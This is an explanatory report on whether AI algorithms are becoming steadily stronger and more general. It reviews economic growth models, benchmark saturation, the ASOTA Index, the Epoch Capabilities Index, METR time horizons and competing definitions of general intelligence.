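# Cumulative progress towards stronger and more general AI algorithms: evidence, indicators and long-run models

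## What is the claim that AI algorithms are becoming steadily stronger and more general?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods engineers use to build and train AI systems. A change in method counts as progress if it yields more performance from the same computing power. AI systems also get better because their makers buy more computers and gather more data, so better algorithms explain only part of the advance in AI over the last decade or so.

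Some economists who study long-run growth treat algorithmic progress as one of the lasting trends of the digital era, along with growth in computing power, data storage and bandwidth. Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, who is prominent among them, dates the digital era from about 1980. It matters to these economists whether algorithmic progress is a decades-long trend or a run of lucky inventions, because only a lasting trend belongs in a model of the world economy.

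### The trends of the digital era

In the 2018 working paper *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth*, Growiec named hardware and software as the two key inputs to production in the digital era and counted AI as a growing part of software. He also complained that economists had not yet designed adequate tools to measure such an economy. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) later quantified these trends in *Hardware and Software*. They reported that data volume, processing power and bandwidth double every 2 to 3 years, while world output doubles every 20 to 30 years. They took their growth rates for the digital quantities from a 2011 study by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López. The rate for world output below is from Growiec (2025), *Sztuczna inteligencja i wzrost gospodarczy w perspektywie technologicznej osobliwości*, a Polish-language book chapter on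 AI and economic growth. The doubling times are calculated from these growth rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing capacity | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Two-way telecommunication capacity | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Stored information | 23% | 3.3 years |
| World output | 2–3% | 23–35 years |

"Every 2 to 3 years" is therefore a rounded, middle figure. Computing capacity grew faster than that and storage a little slower, but the contrast with world output holds however the figure is rounded.

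Growiec and colleagues write that the efficiency of computer algorithms has improved since the 1980s at a pace of the same order of magnitude as the accumulation of digital hardware, so the two rates could differ by a factor of several in either direction. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) summarises a more definite finding from one of the two studies they cite, by Katja Grace (2013), that algorithmic progress contributed 50 to 100% as much to performance as hardware progress did in the several domains Grace examined. For AI in particular, Growiec and colleagues add that algorithmic progress in language models, computer vision and simulated games has almost matched the growth of the computing power behind them, though the exact rates are in dispute.

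All of these figures measure efficiency, or how much computing a given result requires. Growiec gives no rate for improvement in what AI systems can do. In *Industry 4.0?* (2023) he describes a race between companies "towards ever more capable and generally applicable AI". In the Polish chapter he observes that existing tests soon become too easy for new models, and that AI does clearly worse than people at fewer and fewer tasks. These observations are reasonable, but the claim that algorithms become steadily stronger and more general combines a measured trend in efficiency with a trend in ability that Growiec describes without measuring.

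### Algorithm, model, data and computing power

An algorithm is a set of instructions for turning an input into a result. In a payroll program, a programmer writes every rule by hand. Growiec and colleagues use the term "AI algorithm" only for software that can improve its performance from experience and data, even while its design stays the same.

Suppose an engineer wants a program that names the species of bird in a photograph. The data are thousands of photographs, each labelled with the species. The algorithm consists of an architecture, which sets how many adjustable numbers the program contains and how they combine, and a training procedure, which compares the program's guess with the right name, shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this millions of times. The computing power is the hardware that carries out the arithmetic. The result is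 the trained model, a file of numbers (its parameters) that turns a new photograph into a name. A second engineer could run the same algorithm on photographs of mushrooms and get a different model. People often say "the algorithm" when they mean the model, which is misleading here because a model can improve on last year's even if the algorithm behind it hasn't changed.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed over a whole training run, not the number per second. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would then need about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is small by present standards.

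A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs of different sizes, that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Typically, the error falls by a similar proportion each time compute grows tenfold. In an invented example, a method might make 40 errors per 100 answers at 10^20 FLOP, 32 at 10^21 and about 26 at 10^22. Using more compute moves a developer along this curve, while a better algorithm lowers it. If a new method makes only 32 errors at 10^20 FLOP, it has cut the compute needed for that result by a factor of ten, which is its compute-efficiency gain.

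*From AGI to ASI* (2026) likens the effect of better algorithms to owning a larger fleet of computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses one estimate of the rate of progress, in which algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) to train in 2022 would require only about 1,000 in 2024.

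Economists treat algorithms separately from hardware. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec (2025) writes that all production requires some physical action and some code that describes the action, and AI can supply the code. The growth model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the quantity of digital software by multiplying the level of technology, algorithmic efficiency and the volume of compute, so doubling efficiency raises the total as much as doubling compute. Efficiency gains may also take effect sooner. *GATE* (2025), another economic model of AI automation, assumes that a software improvement applies immediately to every existing computer, while a hardware improvement applies only to newly built ones.

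An efficiency ratio cannot measure every algorithmic gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs to progress, and notes that algorithmic advances can also bring qualitatively new capabilities. If the older method could not have produced a result on any existing computer, there is no baseline from which to calculate the ratio.

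The trends in hardware and algorithms are also not independent. Brundage pointed out that some software innovations spread work over more machines, so their value depends on having those machines. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments in a given time and so find better algorithms sooner. Even when computing power and algorithms are listed as separate trends, some of the progress in algorithms is therefore probably a result of growth in computing power.

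### Strength, generality and accumulation

The claim becomes testable once it is separated into strength, generality and accumulation. Strength is how hard the tasks are that a system can do. Generality is how many different kinds of task it can do and how evenly it performs across them. Accumulation means that later improvements keep the earlier ones and add to them or multiply their effects. Growiec et al. do not distinguish between these three, and a reader can easily take evidence for one as evidence for all.

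An algorithm can become stronger without becoming more general, and vice versa. For example, a hypothetical translation program might handle weather forecasts in its first year, commercial contracts in its fifth and poetry in its tenth. It has become much stronger, but it still only translates. A competing program might also start with weather forecasts, translating them clumsily. If ten years later it can also sort photographs, plan delivery routes and add up invoices, all at the same beginner's level, it has become more general without becoming stronger.

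Suppose a third firm attempts no new tasks and only looks for ways to train its old translator with less compute. It finds three improvements, each of which halves the training compute when used alone. If they combine fully, the compute needed falls to one eighth (½ × ½ × ½), and the improvements have accumulated without making the translator stronger or more general. But if all three remove the same waste, the compute needed falls only to one half, even though the firm can truthfully report three separate discoveries of a factor of two.

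Strength can also rise without accumulation. The firm whose systems progressed to poetry may have discarded its method every other year and started again with an unrelated one that happened to work better. Or it may have rented a larger computer each year and never changed the algorithm. A claim that algorithms are becoming stronger and more general must therefore mean that newer methods can do harder or more varied tasks with the same training compute. Otherwise, the claim is about AI systems, and their owners' spending may explain the improvement.

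Cases of accumulation are easy to find. AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep reinforcement learning (training a many-layered network by trial and reward) with traditional tree search (looking ahead through possible moves and replies). The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* cites it as an example of creative recombination. But one program is not enough evidence that most improvements work this way.

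Growiec's own growth model in *Industry 4.0?* allows for the opposite by including a rate at which knowledge decays. He gives three reasons for it: societies have lost knowledge outright, as after the fall of Rome; new findings make old ones obsolete; and a growing stock of knowledge becomes harder for a human brain to search. He thinks the rate is probably very small today because of printing and digital storage. This is convincing for lost knowledge but doesn't apply to obsolescence in AI, because an old training method can be well preserved and still contribute nothing to the systems people now build.

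### General methods and general systems

Generality is also ambiguous. It can refer to a general method, which is an algorithm that engineers can retrain for many domains, or to a general system, which is a single trained model that does many kinds of task without retraining.

DQN, a program by the AI company DeepMind, is a clear example of a general method. In 2015 it reached human-level play on a wide range of Atari video games. Brundage stressed that nobody had to readjust its settings for each game or point out which features of the screen mattered. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained on one game could not play another. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is nearer to a general system, since it uses one set of parameters to translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code.

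Brundage thought the gap between separate capable systems and a single integrated one was important for employment. A customer service worker, for example, has to both perceive and converse. One system that perceives well and another that converses well cannot do the job separately, and combining them may be hard. He also reported a common view at the time that progress had been rapid in the separate sub-fields of AI but more limited on integrated, general systems. He was writing several years before the first large language models, so that view describes AI in 2015 and should not be assumed to hold for later years.

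Growiec draws a related distinction in *Industry 4.0?*. He argues that automation will remain partial until machines improve in breadth, meaning that the same algorithm can perform a wide range of tasks, and in adaptation, meaning that it can learn a variety of new ones. Breadth corresponds closely to a general system. Adaptation is a stricter requirement than a general method, because the machine must do the adapting itself. A method can be general even if engineers must collect data and retrain the model for each new task. Brundage proposed counting this human effort, so that, other things being equal, a result represents more progress if it took less human tuning.

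### What would count against each claim

Increasing strength is the easiest part of the claim to test. Researchers could train old and new algorithms with equal compute, then compare them on a fixed set of hard tasks whose answers had not leaked into the training data. If the new algorithms did no better, this part of the claim would fail, even if the latest products looked impressive. A benchmark on which every recent model scores near 100% cannot be used here because it cannot show differences between them.

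The claim that AI methods are becoming more general would be undermined if each new domain still needed its own specially designed algorithm, or as much hand-tuning as before. The claim that AI systems are becoming more general would be undermined if new models improved only in the areas their developers had trained them for, so that the gap between their best and worst subjects grew. Passing more benchmarks would not rule this out, because twenty tests may all draw on one skill.

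Whether improvements accumulate needs a separate test. Researchers can take a current system, remove one older improvement at a time and retrain it. If performance hardly drops for most of them, the field has been replacing its methods rather than building on them. Researchers can also compare the gains from improvements used separately with the gain from using them together, as with the three halvings above. A graph of rising efficiency is not enough to show accumulation, because efficiency would also rise if each new method replaced a worse one.

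"Steadily" also means that efficiency grows by a similar percentage each year. A few large jumps separated by flat years would contradict this, even if they produced the same average growth over four decades. A slowdown that has only just begun would barely change the average, so evidence for steadiness has to come from dated measurements at many points in the period.

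## What do the long-running indicators of AI capability show?

Few of the benchmarks used to test AI models stay useful for long enough to show a trend. Once all the leading models score near the maximum, a benchmark is saturated, and researchers write a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old scores. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone who had followed a speech recognition benchmark until 2013 might have guessed its 2015 scores fairly well, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

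### How quickly benchmarks wear out

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 of 43 problems, and then solved the last one, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the tier saturated, after it had produced a usable series for fourteen months.

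The number of problems fell from 50 to 43 because Epoch corrected the benchmark in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The 5% and 97.6% scores therefore come from different sets of problems, but this explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%.

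The faults in SWE-bench Verified are harder to fix. In this benchmark, models try to repair real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reported that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorised the expected repair can pass a test that a good programmer would fail, so a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect memorisation rather than skill.

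Anyone who wants a long series has to build it out of many short ones.

### The ASOTA Index

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, combined thousands of benchmarks into one series, much as a stock-market index combines share prices. They named it the Aggregate State of the Art in ML (machine learning) Index, or ASOTA Index. They took their data in November 2024 from Papers With Code, an online database of published results, which then held 8,858 usable pairs of a task and a dataset. An example is translation on a particular collection of English–German texts. Most pairs have only a handful of results, and just 1,106 have ten or more.

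The index grows whenever a benchmark record is broken. For each day, Douglas and Verstyuk take every benchmark with a new record and calculate the percentage improvement over the old one. They average these percentages, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries. Then they multiply the average by the number of records broken that day and divide by the number of benchmarks added to the database during the previous year. The result is the index's growth for the day. Suppose that 20 benchmarks were added in the past year and that today a single record rises from 60% to 66%. That is a 10% improvement, which divided by 20 gives index growth of 0.5%. Dividing only by recent additions, rather than by all benchmarks, prevents obsolete benchmarks from permanently slowing the index's growth.

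Built this way, the index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk give no statistical interval for that figure. Ratings of chess programs, which go back well before the modern AI era, grew at a similar rate. Computing resources doubled about every two years. The annual numbers of AI publications and patents doubled only every ten years over the full five decades of data, although patents have kept pace with the index since 2012.

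Douglas and Verstyuk use a standard production function from economics to explain why research output grows so much more slowly than computing. In this function, 1% more computing raises output by 0.2%, and 1% more researchers raise it by 0.8%. They took the 0.2 from the share of payroll in the US research industry and did not tune it to fit AI progress. With that value, a computing stock that doubles every two years contributes one doubling of output every ten years. The ASOTA Index has grown faster than the formula predicts. They suspect that AI has taken a growing share of all computing, and note that the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia equalled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

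A doubling of the ASOTA Index is hard to interpret. The formula treats benchmarks that report accuracy differently from those that report errors. If an image classifier improves from 90% to 95% accuracy, the gain counts as 5.6% on a benchmark that reports accuracy, but as 50% on one that reports errors, because errors fall from 10% to 5%. The index also rises faster when more researchers submit results, because they break more records. It is good evidence that researchers kept breaking records across a very wide range of tasks, but it cannot measure how fast ability grew.

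### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared models that had never taken the same test. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that each model has a single capability, C, that each benchmark has a single difficulty, D, and that the score depends on the gap between the two:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

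The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty. Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

An invented example with three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, shows how the stitching works. The difficulty of the easy benchmark is set to 0. Model A scores 73% on it, which the formula turns into a capability of 1, and model B scores 88%, which gives a capability of 2. Model B also scores 27% on the hard benchmark. Since its capability is 2, that benchmark must have a difficulty of 3. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. Model C is therefore two units ahead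 of model A, even though they share no benchmark.

The difficulty of 0 in this example was arbitrary, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the gaps, and so all the predicted scores, the same. The size of the unit is arbitrary too. Capabilities of 10, 20 and 30, a hard benchmark at 30 and slopes of 0.1 would fit the three models just as well. Ho and colleagues had to fix both by convention, so they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's published index uses larger numbers, with GPT-4 at about 126 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an undated Epoch page) and GPT-6 Astra at 167 (Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Differences between scores can be compared, so it makes sense to say that progress was twice as fast in one period as in another. But the scores do not mean that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4, just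 as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

On the original scale, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the strongest setting of GPT-5. The points lie close to a straight line, which is informative because the method uses no information about dates or training compute that could have produced this pattern.

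The scale itself has some weaknesses. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the result without adding any information. The newest benchmarks probably appear harder than they are, since few models have done well on them yet. The collection also over-represents mathematics and reasoning. A single number can't show that a model is unusually good at one subject, but the formula still predicts most scores quite well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

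### METR's time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. If no attempt gives a usable time, an expert estimates one.

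Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is almost the same formula as the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of the benchmark's difficulty. But METR measures difficulty separately, whereas the ECI infers it from the models' own scores. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, the formula predicts 50% success on one-hour tasks, 80% on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

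A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on its own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's measurements page, explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also reflects an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, and the chance on each task can be very different. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

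The table gives the horizons of some leading models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which introduced an enlarged set of 228 tasks in January 2026. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a later METR post, and its interval comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

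| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3–66 h |
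| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 h | none |

METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, so the rows up to Opus 4.5 are slightly out of date. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, so the horizon came out too long. METR (2026) reported in a post on its modelling assumptions that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This matters little for the trend, because a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling.

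According to the same post, when METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened its curve and so lengthened its horizon. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few tasks from one benchmark, RE-Bench. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

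METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, and this uncertainty grows as models improve. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. In early 2026 it had no task longer than 30 hours and only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of those 31. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR staff urged caution about its result, and in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

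In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier series. At that pace, the horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI began to release Astra.

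### Has progress accelerated since 2024?

None of the three series goes back to 1980, when Growiec says the digital era began. The ASOTA Index begins in earnest in 2009, and METR's time horizons begin in 2019. The series can show whether progress was steady over the years they cover. Both the ECI and the time horizons suggest that it sped up from about 2024.

Ho and colleagues looked for a bend in the trend by fitting two straight lines to the best models' scores, joined at the point that best fit the data. Capability grew by 0.35 units a year before the bend, in April 2024, and by 0.69 afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for declaring an acceleration. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average, so the bend would be weak evidence on its own.

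METR's series shows much the same thing. Its horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. With the enlarged set of tasks, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards (with an interval of 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which is also the most dependent on a few recent models and on the choice of tasks. With the older set of tasks, the figure for the same period was 109 days.

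In the table, GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are 35 months and a factor of about 205 apart, which implies a doubling roughly every four and a half months. Some of this could be noise, but taking GPT-4 at the top of its interval and Opus 4.6 at the bottom lengthens the doubling time only to a little over six months. So the case for exponential growth is strong, and growth since 2023 has probably been faster than the seven-month doubling of the full series. It is unclear from this evidence whether the true doubling time since 2024 is three months or five.

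The trend after 2024 is less clear. Epoch's undated page on the acceleration gives ECI growth of about 15 points a year after April 2024, using data to December 2025. A later Epoch page, from September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of almost 16 points a year. These figures suggest that the pace increased once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

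An assessment of a single company suggests a second acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's own benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, but warns that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, and that the index covers only tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't examine the calculation properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

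The unreleased models may account for some of the difference from Epoch's figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He argues that the internal models rule this out. If he is right, public indicators will not show an acceleration until companies release the models that produced it. Still, a year of data from one company is too little to establish a new trend for the field.

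### Test tasks and real work

A straight line on METR's chart shows that models are improving steadily at METR's tasks, but critics doubt that these tasks resemble most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He draws partly on differences from real work that METR itself had listed: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other people or agents, and very few penalize mistakes. METR found in its original study that models did worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and reported similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

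OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses records of the company's own research work to estimate how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work in October was therefore probably no more than about three hours, whereas METR's tasks suggested a horizon of roughly a working week.

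Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. He is convincing about the level of capability, since a one-week horizon, taken as a forecast for ordinary research work, is too long by a factor of about ten. His case is weaker on the rate of growth. OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam uses a stricter standard of 80% success, by which the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. These findings can both be true if agents are getting better at difficult work faster than they are becoming reliable.

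The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is therefore unclear how far the measured trend applies to work whose quality is hard to check.

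### What the indicators mix together

All three indicators measure finished AI systems, so they combine the effects of training compute, data, algorithms and the tools around the model. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so a larger training run can raise an ECI score by itself. They needed separate figures for each model's training compute to estimate algorithmic progress from the ECI.

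In 2025 the best score on FrontierMath as a whole rose from about 10% to about 25%, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, write that such improvements came largely without larger training runs. They credit reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. This is an advance in method, but a reasoning model also uses more computing for each answer, and a benchmark score does not separate the better method from the extra computing.

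New training data can raise a score, just as a better algorithm can. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which is where the best models of 2025 scored, and that all 14 tasks' topics were public. A company that gathered more examples on those topics, even without meaning to influence the result, could lengthen its model's measured time horizon without changing its training method.

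The software around a model can also affect its measured capability, even when the model's algorithm and parameters stay the same. To act on a computer, a model needs a scaffold, which is the software that passes it instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. METR changed its evaluation software in January 2026 and ran the same models on the same tasks with the old and new versions. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences are within METR's wide intervals, but in a task-by-task comparison GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software.

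## Are AI systems becoming more general, or only better at more tests?

The ECI and METR's time horizon each express a model's ability as a single number, so neither can show how broad that ability is. Researchers have proposed several measures of generality, and these can give different results for the same system.

### What the rival measures count

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the widest definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine placing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, where it earns rewards for doing well. Its score is a weighted sum of those rewards:

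Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 32 times as much as a 15-bit one. An agent can therefore fail in most complicated environments and lose little of its score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment, but it gives theorists a fixed scale. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes machine intelligence as a continuum that ends in Universal AI, an idealised agent that would get the highest possible score.

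François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) against measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from 50 games and the other from 50 million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

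In a 2021 article in *Scientific Reports*, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated generality from capability. They plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, and a sharper fall in the curve means the agent is more general. A perfectly general agent solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. That level may be low, so a weak agent can still be perfectly general.

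*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper tests for this using ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by analysing test results. Each domain contributes up to 10% to an overall AGI Score.

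### Two systems with the same average

A hypothetical test shows how far these measures can diverge. It covers ten subjects, each with one task at every difficulty level from 1 to 10. System A solves only levels 1 to 5 in every subject. System B solves all ten levels in five subjects and none in the other five. Each system solves 50 of the 100 tasks.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
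| Average score over the ten subjects | 50% | 50% |
| Average of the highest level solved in each subject | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the highest level solved | 0 | 5 |
| Score if each level counts half as much as the level below | 97% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of the ten subject scores | 50% | 0% |

The systems score the same on the kind of average that Hendrycks and colleagues use. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would rate them equally capable but call A perfectly general, because its highest level is the same in every subject. The fourth row uses weights like Legg and Hutter's, but based on difficulty instead of program length. A scores higher there because it has missed only the tasks that carry the least weight. We can't compare the systems under Chollet's definition without knowing how much training each one needed.

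The last row is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, and proposes a measure that accounts for how coherent the abilities are. Reynolds (2025) raises the same objection in *From Checklists to Clusters*, with the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. It would earn nine points for its speed, but he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent.

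Hendrycks and colleagues assessed two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, and gave both zero for memory storage. The table shows how much each domain contributes to the overall score, out of a maximum of 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
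| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 has some ability in nine domains, compared with six for GPT-4, so by this count it is clearly broader. Ten of the thirty points it gained come from seeing and hearing. Its scores are no more even in absolute terms. The gap between the best and worst domains grew from 8 points to 10, and the standard deviation, calculated from the table, rose from 2.7 points to 3.1. Part of this rise was to be expected, because a model that scores near zero in almost every domain has little room to be uneven. Relative to the average score, the standard deviation fell from about 100% to 55%.

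GPT-5 scored zero for storage because of the test conditions. A system must recall new information in a new session, without search tools, and in many of the examples after 48 hours or a week of other experience. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training will fail unless it has another way to keep what it learned. This is an important weakness in an assistant, though software that saves notes between sessions can hide it.

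Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally because they did not know which ones matter most in a machine. On-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts how people do on other mental tests, but they warn that this may not be true of AI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they also dropped six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives sensory and motor ability half the weight in its generality score. A system with perfect cognitive abilities but no body could therefore score 100% on the first scale but only 50% on the second.

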